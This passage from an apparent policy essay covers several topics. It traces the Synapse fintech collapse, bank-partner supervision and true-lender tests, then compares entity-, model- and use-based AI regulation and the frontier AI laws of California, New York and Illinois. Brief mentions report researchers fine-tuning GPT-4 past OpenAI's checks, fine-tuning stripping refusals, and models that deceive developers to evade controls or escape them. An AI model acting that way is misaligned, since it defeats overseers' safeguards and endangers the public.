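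The losses were also uneven across customers. One Yotta customer told the trade publication Banking Dive that he had received $1 of roughly $30,000, and another had received none of his $10,000. In California alone, at least 18,155 Yotta customers lost access to at least $28 million. The CFPB's complaint against Synapse described people who could not pay for food, rent or hospital bills.

Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays when a bank fails and no bank had failed. The CFPB sued Synapse in August 2025 and obtained a judgment with a $1 penalty, which made Synapse's victims eligible for payment from a federal fund for victims of companies that break consumer finance law. In November it allocated them $46,248,291, nearly as much as the $47.3 million the fund had available at the end of September. That would cover about half to three-quarters of the estimated gap. In May 2026, California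 DFPI told customers in its *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) that the CFPB had not yet started taking claims.

The bankruptcy court had dismissed Synapse's case by then, after the trustee failed to find a buyer. She had offered the company's records to federal and state regulators, but by February 2025 none had agreed to take them, because preserving them was expensive and complex.

### Regulating an app through its bank

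American bank regulators oversee an app like Yotta mostly through its bank, so the app company has to satisfy the bank even though it may never meet an examiner. In joint guidance on third-party relationships issued in June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC told banks that they remain responsible for work they hand to other companies. A bank should investigate a partner before signing, secure access to the information it needs, monitor the partner's work and plan for the relationship to end. If examiners find that a bank is failing to do this, its regulator can order it to improve or stop it from taking on new partners.

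None of the banks working with Synapse had a reliable view of the whole chain of companies, and each could describe its own role as narrow. Evolve said it could not reconcile the brokerage accounts with its own deposits, and it found the ledger hard to interpret without Synapse's staff. AMG had no official relationship with any app or its customers. Lineage said it had never signed agreements with the customers and had nothing to do with Synapse Brokerage.

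Some of the banks were willing to lose Synapse's business. Lineage ended its contract, and American Bank had asked to wind down its relationship before the bankruptcy. But their leaving did not fix the ledger, and Synapse had other banks to use. Over several months, Synapse Brokerage moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks. Goodhart saw this weakness in governing outsiders through their suppliers.

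The regulators were also slow. The FDIC issued an order against Lineage over its partnerships with fintech companies in January 2024, months after the apps had moved their customers. Federal Reserve examiners found in 2023 that Evolve was managing the risks of such partnerships badly, but the Federal Reserve did not issue a public order until June 2024, after the accounts had frozen. It said the order was independent of the bankruptcy. Because the cause of the shortfall is unknown, no one can say whether earlier orders would have prevented it.

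Lineage agreed to another FDIC order in July 2026. By September it had renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and was turning to community banking, as reported in PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026).

A supervised supplier can police its customers only to the extent that it can see what they do and is willing to lose their business. Both limits apply to AI developers that enforce rules on customers by contract. A reseller or cloud host can keep a developer from seeing how customers use its model, much as Synapse kept the banks from seeing their customers' activity. Cutting off an app is usually less dangerous in AI, though, because users can normally find a replacement for something like a homework helper, while a bank that suddenly drops a partner may lock people out of their savings.

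### A rule about records

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule to address the banks' lack of information. *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024) would require a bank that holds pooled accounts used for payments to keep records of who owns the money and how much each owner has. If another company kept those records, the bank would need "direct, continuous, and unrestricted access" to them.

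The proposal's stated purpose was to let the FDIC pay insurance claims quickly after a bank failed. Synapse was a middleman, but the same records would help in that case too, since the banks could work out whom to pay without the middleman's staff. The proposal would not have insured customers against a middleman's failure, so they would still have lost any money that was truly missing, but daily access to the records might have exposed the gap while it was smaller.

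The law firm Sidley objected to the cost of the proposal. Its *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2024) said the FDIC had greatly underestimated the burden and predicted that banks would pass it on to the companies that deal with customers. In March 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC withdrew three other proposals. It did not withdraw this one or indicate its plans for it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The rule was therefore still only a proposal, and banks had no duty to comply.

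### California goes after the apps

California's consumer finance law covers anyone who offers a financial product to the state's residents, and its list of such products includes taking deposits, transmitting money and holding money for consumers. Because this is an activity trigger, California could apply the law to Yotta without going through a bank, even though Yotta had no bank charter.

In May 2026 Yotta agreed to pay a $1 million penalty for deceiving customers about the safety of their money. The penalty rises to $48 million if Yotta misses a payment. The money goes to the state, and customers have to seek compensation from the federal fund.

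The regulator had treated Juno, another app that used Synapse, differently. California DFPI's *Desist and Refrain Order* (2025) required Juno to repay its Californian customers within 60 days. At least 3,657 of them had lost access to a total of $6 million or more. The state also announced that it intended to impose a penalty of about $9.1 million, or $2,500 for each of those customers. Many Juno and Yotta users still didn't have their money that November, well after the 60 days had passed.

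An activity-based law therefore reached companies that bank regulation had missed, but only more than a year after the money disappeared. Regulators can use a rule against deceptive advertising to punish an app for promising too much, but the rule is a poor substitute for checking the ledger every day.

### Who is the true lender?

In the Synapse case, it was hard to find out where the money was. In lending partnerships, by contrast, the parties may agree on every fact and still dispute which company made the loan. The answer matters because federal law lets a bank charge out-of-state borrowers the interest rate its home state allows, while a lender without a bank charter generally has to obey the limit in the borrower's state.

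Suppose a state caps interest at 36%. An online company advertises a $1,000 loan at 120%, decides who qualifies and handles the payments. A bank in a state with no cap signs the contract and provides the $1,000, then sells the loan to the company three days later for $1,010. The interest rate is probably legal if the bank counts as the lender, but it breaks the cap if the company does.

Courts and legislators have used several tests:

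- **The name on the contract.** The bank is the lender if the contract names it or if it provides the money at the start. The OCC adopted a rule along these lines in 2020, and Congress repealed it in 2021.
- **The predominant economic interest.** The lender is whoever stands to gain most of the profit and bear most of the losses. In the example, that is the online company.
- **All the circumstances.** A court also considers who designed and marketed the loan, who approved borrowers and who agreed to cover the bank's legal costs.

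Illinois wrote the second and third tests into a 2021 law. The law also treats a company as the lender if it markets or arranges the loan and has the right to buy it.

West Virginia's highest court applied the economic test in *CashCall v. Morrisey* (2014). CashCall, a California company, marketed loans that a small South Dakota bank nominally made. CashCall bought the loans within days, paid the bank more than the amount lent and promised to cover the bank's losses. The bank had to use CashCall's standards for approving borrowers. The court upheld the finding that CashCall was the true lender, so the bank's right to charge higher interest did not protect CashCall.

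The first test is much easier to apply, since a bank and its partner can tell in advance who the lender is. It is also easy to exploit, because they can choose whose name to put on the contract. The economic test is harder to evade but less predictable. A quick sale doesn't by itself prove that the seller wasn't the lender, since mortgage lenders routinely sell their loans to Fannie Mae within weeks and are still the lenders.

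Some online lenders are now trying to buy banks. OppFi and Enova have announced acquisitions worth a combined $499 million, and 20 state attorneys general have objected (PYMNTS, *OppFi and Enova Bank Deals Put Lending Economics Under Scrutiny*, 2026). If a lender owns the bank, the company that signs the contract and the company that earns the profit belong to the same group, which leaves much less room to dispute who the lender is. The group would have to accept bank supervision, but it might escape the interest caps of its borrowers' states, so bank regulation can be the lighter option for a high-cost lender.

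## The argument over regulating the company, the model or the use

Financial regulators have long argued about whether to base rules on the company or the activity. People who write AI laws now have a similar argument, with the model as a third option. They have borrowed the term "entity-based" from finance but often mean something different by it.

### Constraining a firm or an activity

*Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, sorts financial rules by what they constrain. An activity-based measure constrains one activity on its own, and regulators set it by looking only at that activity. An entity-based measure constrains a combination of activities inside one firm.

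Mortgage lending has rules of both types. A loan-to-value limit stops a lender from lending more than, say, 80% of a house's value. To enforce it, a supervisor needs to know only the size of the loan and the value of the house. A capital requirement compares the shareholders' money in a bank with all the bank's loans, so it links how the bank funds itself to what it does with the money. A mortgage that is safe in one bank may be dangerous in another that has borrowed too much.

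Whether activity-based or entity-based rules work better depends on how the trouble starts. If payments could break down while every payment company was still solvent, regulators should set standards for payments. They should constrain the firms themselves when an activity would stop because those firms had failed. Borio and colleagues think the core of financial regulation has to be entity-based, because the main sources of crises are combinations of activities within a firm, such as borrowing heavily to make loans, or funding long-term assets with money that lenders can soon take back, as the conduits did in 2007.

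They still recommend using both types of rule, "in a belt-and-braces approach", because each leaves gaps, as a staff illustration from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) shows. If a rule covers only one type of company, the activity can move to another type, as much American mortgage lending did after 2008. If a rule covers only one activity, companies can switch to a similar one that it leaves out. For example, a company might respond to a rule on chatbots for children by relabelling its product as a chatbot for families.

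Borio and colleagues dispute the common claim that activity-based rules treat competitors equally, which is often expressed as "same activity, same regulation". If one company handles 60% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, a rule meant to protect the whole system should demand more of the larger company, because an outage there would stop most payments. The larger company would then have higher costs, even though both do the same thing. An entity-based rule with the same aim would also be stricter for the larger company, so neither type guarantees equal treatment.

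Activity-based rules also tend to apply unevenly across firms. Borio and colleagues note that loan-to-value limits may apply only to banks, which leaves room for arbitrage. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities* describes uniform coverage of all financial firms as highly unusual, particularly in the United States.

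Fernando Restoy, also of the BIS, had already seen a strong case in *Fintech regulation* (2021) for "relying more, and not less, on entity-based rules" for large technology companies that had started to offer financial services. In China, two such companies handled 94% of mobile payments, according to *Regulating big techs in finance* (2021) by Carstens, Claessens and colleagues. They thought the usual licensing rules for payment companies suited small money-transfer businesses better than companies of that size.

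A year later, *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022), which Restoy co-wrote, explained the problem more fully. It pointed out that many technology groups already follow activity-based rules through their financial subsidiaries. The greatest risks come from the way a group combines its businesses, for example by using the same customer data and computer systems for shopping, messaging and loans. A supervisor of the payments subsidiary may have no legal power to get information from the rest of the group. The paper considers two solutions. Regulators could make the group separate its financial business from everything else, or they could place duties on the whole group, mainly about governance, conduct and keeping services running.

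A large AI developer is somewhat like these groups because it may train models, run a chatbot, sell access through an API and use its own unreleased models for research, all with the same staff and security. A typical wrapper company has one product and no comparable combination of activities to constrain. The BIS argument for entity-based rules therefore supports supervising large developers as whole companies, but it gives little reason to supervise the maker of a homework helper that way.

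### A billion dollars a year

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing power.

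The two authors estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let a government with few AI experts concentrate on those firms. The authors don't settle which duties the law should impose. The lightest rules would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and how they test for danger. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest might resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

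Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Dean Ball was a policy researcher when he wrote the paper, before he joined the White House's science and technology office. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A law like the one in the paper would almost certainly cover OpenAI, though it might suit the company better than a law that regulated each model separately.

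Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly use "entity-based" to describe who is covered, whereas the BIS economists use it for what a rule constrains. These are separate choices, and a legislature can combine them in any way:

| | Constrains one activity | Constrains a firm's activities together |
|---|---|---|
| Covers certain companies | A loan-to-value limit that applies only to banks | Bank capital requirements; the regime that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer |
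| Covers anyone who does a certain thing | An age check for every chatbot offered to children | Security and governance duties for anyone who has trained a model above a compute threshold |

Their preferred regime is entity-based in both senses, because they also want the duties to cover a developer's risky activities as a whole. They discuss the combination in the bottom right corner as a possible intermediate step. California's SB 53 has a mixed trigger, and most of its duties apply only when both the model and the company are large, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

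### The case against counting compute

The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with bills such as California's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A later amendment also required the training to have cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

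Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that OpenAI's o1 undermined the idea behind the training-compute threshold. The model gave better answers when it ran for longer, and the threshold doesn't count computing power used after training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many of the leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

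Legislators would also have to define what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on its final training run, another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems, and 10²⁵ on an attempt that crashed. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold, but the model falls below it if the law excludes either of the extra amounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen if models keep learning while people use them, or if a covered model discovers a better design for a smaller one. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work around the answers.

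A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. A law could instead apply when a model shows dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think that would discourage developers from looking for them.

Several papers support much of this criticism. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the thresholds still ignore the computing power a model uses after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A spending threshold would also depend on companies' own figures, but companies already have to keep accounts, and auditors know how to check them.

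The alternatives also have problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer would struggle to know before training whether its model would qualify, and the best score keeps changing. The paper acknowledges that such a time limit is problematic and suggests that this helps explain why rules more often use compute, revenue or spending. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping compute thresholds as an initial filter for models that may be highly capable, and basing rules about what happens after training on something other than compute.

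A spending threshold needs definitions too. The sample text counts only work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad, roughly human abilities. A company that also sells cloud services or advertising could argue about which engineers and machines to include. But almost any reasonable definition would cover a developer that spends many billions on AI, so the arguments would mostly concern companies close to the threshold. With a compute threshold, a small model from the largest developer can fall below the line even if it is one of the best in the world.

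### Dangers that no single model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against model-based rules because some dangers don't come from any one model. This would be true even if compute were a perfect measure of capability. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable AI agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. BIS makes a similar argument about combinations inside a firm.

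Supervising the whole company also avoids having to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to say which changes count. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) predicts that a related ambiguity, over where a model ends and the system around it begins, will put duties on the wrong companies, duplicate them or leave gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a covered developer report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or offering. Between these reports, it would also have to disclose major decisions, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

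Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows more directly from bank regulation. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and Mehta would similarly require more testing and tighter controls for models that could do more damage. His estimate of the potential damage is

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the compute used to train the model, *A* is how independently it can act and *R* is how many systems and people it can affect. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. With invented numbers, a model with *C* = 100, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 would score 40. If its developer kept the same model in a closed test environment, with *R* at 0.02, it would score 1.6. Mehta would set a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, so that nobody could treat isolation as proof of safety.

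Mehta would also designate some developers as "systemically important", as regulators do with the largest banks, and base their requirements on the company's overall footprint. The proposal covers only models that developers use internally, so it would not apply to wrappers. As a reason for caution, he notes that American regulators tightened their framework for designating important financial firms in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of it. Legislators who choose company triggers can expect similar fights over which companies to designate.

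### The Texas bill

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of rules on uses is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, healthcare, education or a job.

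The bill defined "decision" very broadly. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Using a chatbot to help write the job description might also have required one. Ball and Ramakrishnan apply this example to a small business, although they say the bill exempted users that count as small under federal rules. The example applies equally to a medium-sized employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the paperwork would discourage companies from using AI, and that managers would centralise decisions better left to staff who could experiment.

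A better-written bill would avoid some of these problems, but it would still put certain duties on the wrong people. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive or blackmail its users, the users can't easily detect the tendency, let alone remove it. Legislators would also have to predict which uses of the technology will be important, even though new ones keep appearing.

These are good reasons to put duties about the model on its developer, but they have much less force against a narrow rule about a product. HB 1709 would have made ordinary businesses answer technical questions about systems they hadn't built, whereas an age check is something the app company controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified, and limit their proposal to the new risks of the most advanced systems. Their proposal would put no duties on a company that sells a homework helper,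 and they don't claim that it should.

### Subsidiaries and cheaper models

A developer might try to avoid a $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this before. Bank regulators use common-control tests to treat connected companies as one, labour law has a similar test for businesses that operate together, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt to hide a frontier company would probably be obvious, because so few companies could claim to be at the frontier.

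This answer is convincing where one company controls the others. But mortgage lending moved largely to independent lenders, which a common-control test would not have connected to the banks they replaced. The test would also miss an independent company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further. That company has no parent whose budget a regulator could add to the company's own, and the original developer has already paid for most of the work.

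Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. If many cheaper models could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss most of the relevant developers. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. A second set of entity-based rules might work if only a few companies were involved, but they doubt the number would stay that small. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They most clearly support heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

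They argue that the frontier would need its own rules even then, because the most capable systems may be dangerous in new ways or to a greater degree. That seems right, and regulators would learn about new dangers earliest by watching the companies likely to meet them first. But their own evidence against compute thresholds suggests the gap is serious. If a small model can match a much larger one from a few months earlier, a company can presumably reach the same capability with much less money as well as less compute. *Beyond Training* lists several ways for a developer to reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones, and both could also keep a company below a spending threshold.

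Kristian Stout raised a broader objection in May 2026, replying to a later post by Ball. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, he complained that the debate treats AI as a single thing to govern when it has layers, and that the hard question is where the risk attaches. Companies that modify other companies' models are one of the layers between the frontier developer and the public.

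### Three ways to deal with modified models

Williams and colleagues assume that governments will regulate upstream developers in some way, and ask what would remain to be done about the companies that modify those developers' models. They focus on the EU and the UK.

There are many such companies. Williams and colleagues report that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. In research they cite, most of the techniques studied for modifying models improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

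Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers to make a laboratory assistant, and the new version is more likely to explain how to make poisons. Williams and colleagues compare three responses.

A government could regulate the small company directly. The company might have to register, test the new version of the model, repair its safeguards and report accidents. The regulator could then act against the company without waiting for the upstream developer. But such a law could apply to thousands of companies, and the cost would fall hardest on the smallest. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the law because they didn't expect to be caught. The company may also be unable to tell how its fine-tuning has changed the model.

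The government could instead make the upstream developer limit what its customers do. The developer might have to check customers' identities, test what happens when someone modifies its model and watch for dangerous fine-tuning. It might also have to block or examine any fine-tuning that used more than, for example, 10% of the compute that went into the original model. In the EU, suppliers of certain chemicals that could be used in explosives have a comparable duty to check that buyers have a legitimate reason for wanting them. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many developers already do some of these things.

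Regulating deployers through the model's developer has weaknesses similar to those of regulating apps through their banks. If the developer misses a problem or doesn't act, the regulator may have no power over the company that caused it. Researchers have used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, getting past the service's checks. Many of the duties placed on developers would be impractical for open-weight models. A cautious developer might also forbid useful modifications or store customers' conversations for longer than it needs to.

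Williams and colleagues see a risk of arbitrage here too. If a law stopped only a developer's main company from training on certain data, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do it. They suggest the law could make whoever has ultimate economic authority over the work responsible for it, which is similar to the economic test for a true lender.

The third option is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them. Tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and a company pays only if harm occurs. But an injured person would have to prove that a particular company was careless and that this caused the harm, usually with far less information than the company has. Small companies may never read the guidance, though courts could use it to decide what counts as reasonable care.

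Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both upstream developers and those who modify their models. They say governments that regulate upstream developers should also make them plan for how others might modify their models. Meanwhile, regulators should look for cases where modified models cause harm, and consider direct rules if the other measures leave too much risk. The EU has already gone some way towards direct rules, since under its AI Act a modified model may count as a new one.

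They also sketch what the direct rules might look like. A company would have duties only if it had modified a model that the law already covered, and had either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had some other reason to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. A warning from the upstream developer or the use of a large amount of compute could be such a reason. The company would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with that risk.

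The case for waiting rests partly on a lack of evidence. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. The lack of evidence is also a problem for their plan, because regulators can't easily monitor harm from modified models if nobody records which products use them. Regulators might therefore need a simple register before they can gather the evidence to justify anything stricter. Williams and colleagues mention registration as a light duty that could help regulators learn about these companies, but in their sketch it applies only to companies whose changes are already suspect.

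The word "knowingly" may also leave out companies that weaken a model's safeguards by accident, which can happen even when they fine-tune on harmless data. Aviation regulators in the United States and the EU are stricter, requiring anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft to show how it affects the safety of the whole aircraft, regardless of intent. A similar rule for AI would catch more accidentally weakened safeguards, but at a high cost to the many companies whose changes are harmless.

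Williams and colleagues leave out companies that use a model as it is, but they count prompting and the software built around a model as modifications. The homework helper, with its hidden instructions to act as a maths tutor, could therefore qualify as a modified model. Its maker, who hasn't altered the safeguards, would still be unlikely to have duties under their sketch, because a missing age check is not the kind of risk they have in mind. A school that gave its pupils an ordinary chatbot would be outside their scope.

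That is a reasonable limit for a paper about companies that can undo an upstream developer's safety work. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that deployers are the ones who adapt a model to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. If the harm comes from giving a sound model to the wrong audience, neither a spending threshold nor a rule on modified models would prevent it. Protection would have to come from general law or a rule about the service itself.

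## Frontier developer laws in California, New York and Illinois

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. All three laws cover a developer if its model exceeds a compute threshold, and the developer's duties depend on whether its revenue exceeds a second threshold. A company that only builds products on someone else's model has no duties under these laws, however many customers it has.

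California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but its heaviest duties start a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one template with local additions.

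### Who counts as a frontier developer

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model, one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications."

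A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adding 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. But the definitions don't mention the other compute that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about, such as what an older model uses to write practice problems, so developers and regulators could still disagree about whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

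In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has personally used enough compute, or intends to. ("Person" includes companies.) That means two totals matter:

- the model's total, which is the original training plus every later modification
- the company's own total, which is what this one company has used, or intends to use, to train the model

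Both have to pass the threshold. Illinois's definition is shorter. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, but is less clear about whose compute counts.

A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this kind of common-control test for a spending threshold. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would probably count as large because of its grocery sales.

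Affiliates' revenue counts towards a developer's total, but their compute does not. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's SB 53 has no such definition, but courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and might well count the two companies' compute together.

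Because the heavier duties depend on revenue, a lab that raised $5 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the best in the world. Counting spending instead would avoid this drawback.

California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. An amendment raised it to $500 million and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York first used compute to decide which developers were large, then amended its law to adopt California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

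California's definitions may change again. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state agency must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the final law the agency can only advise the legislature.

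### Duties and dates

All three laws are about catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

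| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
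| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for enforcement | Large frontier developers | No such duty | From January 2027, renewed every two years | From January 2027, renewed every year |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | No such duty | No such duty | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | Large frontier developers | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |

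The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

A critical safety incident can be actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury that results from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

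A safety framework describes how a large developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects the weights and manages internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days, but it largely chooses the content itself. A regulator can penalise the developer for breaking its own framework, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety the framework must achieve.

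Illinois's audits are meant to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result, and the developer must show it unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that becomes large after the start date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor examines the developer's compliance and internal controls, so it has no reason to examine a company that makes an app with the model.

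The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the attorney general can't seek the million-dollar penalties against it. Illinois and New York also ruled out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. New York assigned enforcement of the filing duty, and most of the day-to-day work, to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

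### Four companies under the definitions

Suppose a large lab earns $20 billion a year and has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A smaller lab earns $100 million and has released an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. A fine-tuner downloads the smaller lab's model and trains it further with 10²⁴ operations. A wrapper company has never trained a model, but earns $1 billion from an assistant that calls the large lab's model through an API.

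| Company | Status | Words that decide it | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Large frontier developer | "in excess of five hundred million dollars" | Everything in the table of duties, depending on the state |
| Lab with $100 million in revenue | Frontier developer | The same words, which it doesn't meet | Transparency reports, incident reports and honesty about catastrophic risk |
| Fine-tuner | Outside the law in California and New York, and probably in Illinois | "the person has used, or intends to use" | Nothing |
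| Wrapper with $1 billion in revenue | Outside all three laws | "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | Nothing |

The smaller lab's status depends partly on who controls it. If the wrapper company bought a controlling stake, their combined revenue would be $1.1 billion and the lab would become a large frontier developer. The wrapper company still wouldn't be a frontier developer, because it would have trained nothing. An investor that put in billions without gaining control would not be an affiliate, so its revenue wouldn't count.

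The fine-tuned model took 2.01 × 10²⁶ operations in total, so it is still a frontier model. But the fine-tuner's own compute is only 1% of the threshold, so it would have to use about a hundred times as much to become a frontier developer in California or New York. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than that, although even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

The Illinois law is somewhat ambiguous. A regulator could argue that the fine-tuner trained a frontier model, and that the model's total compute of 2.01 × 10²⁶ "meets the technical specifications" because those specifications include the original run. The more natural reading is that the person doing the training must use that much compute themselves, which would exempt the fine-tuner. Davis Wright Tremaine's view that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions supports this reading. The law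 isn't in force yet, so no court has had to decide.

If the fine-tuner is outside the law, its version can be a frontier model without any company having to publish a transparency report on it. The smaller lab reported on the version it released. The lab also has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but none of the laws makes clear whether a version that someone else has modified still counts as one of the lab's models for this purpose.

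The wrapper's revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise interprets New York's law to mean that companies that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. If the wrapper company began a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ operations, it would move straight into the top tier.

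New York and Illinois allow a penalty of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. The clause probably reaches only large frontier developers, because only they have to file a statement. The wording leaves some doubt, since neither law defines a large frontier model, and a cloud host, or perhaps even a wrapper, might be said to operate one.

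### What the wrapper's users get

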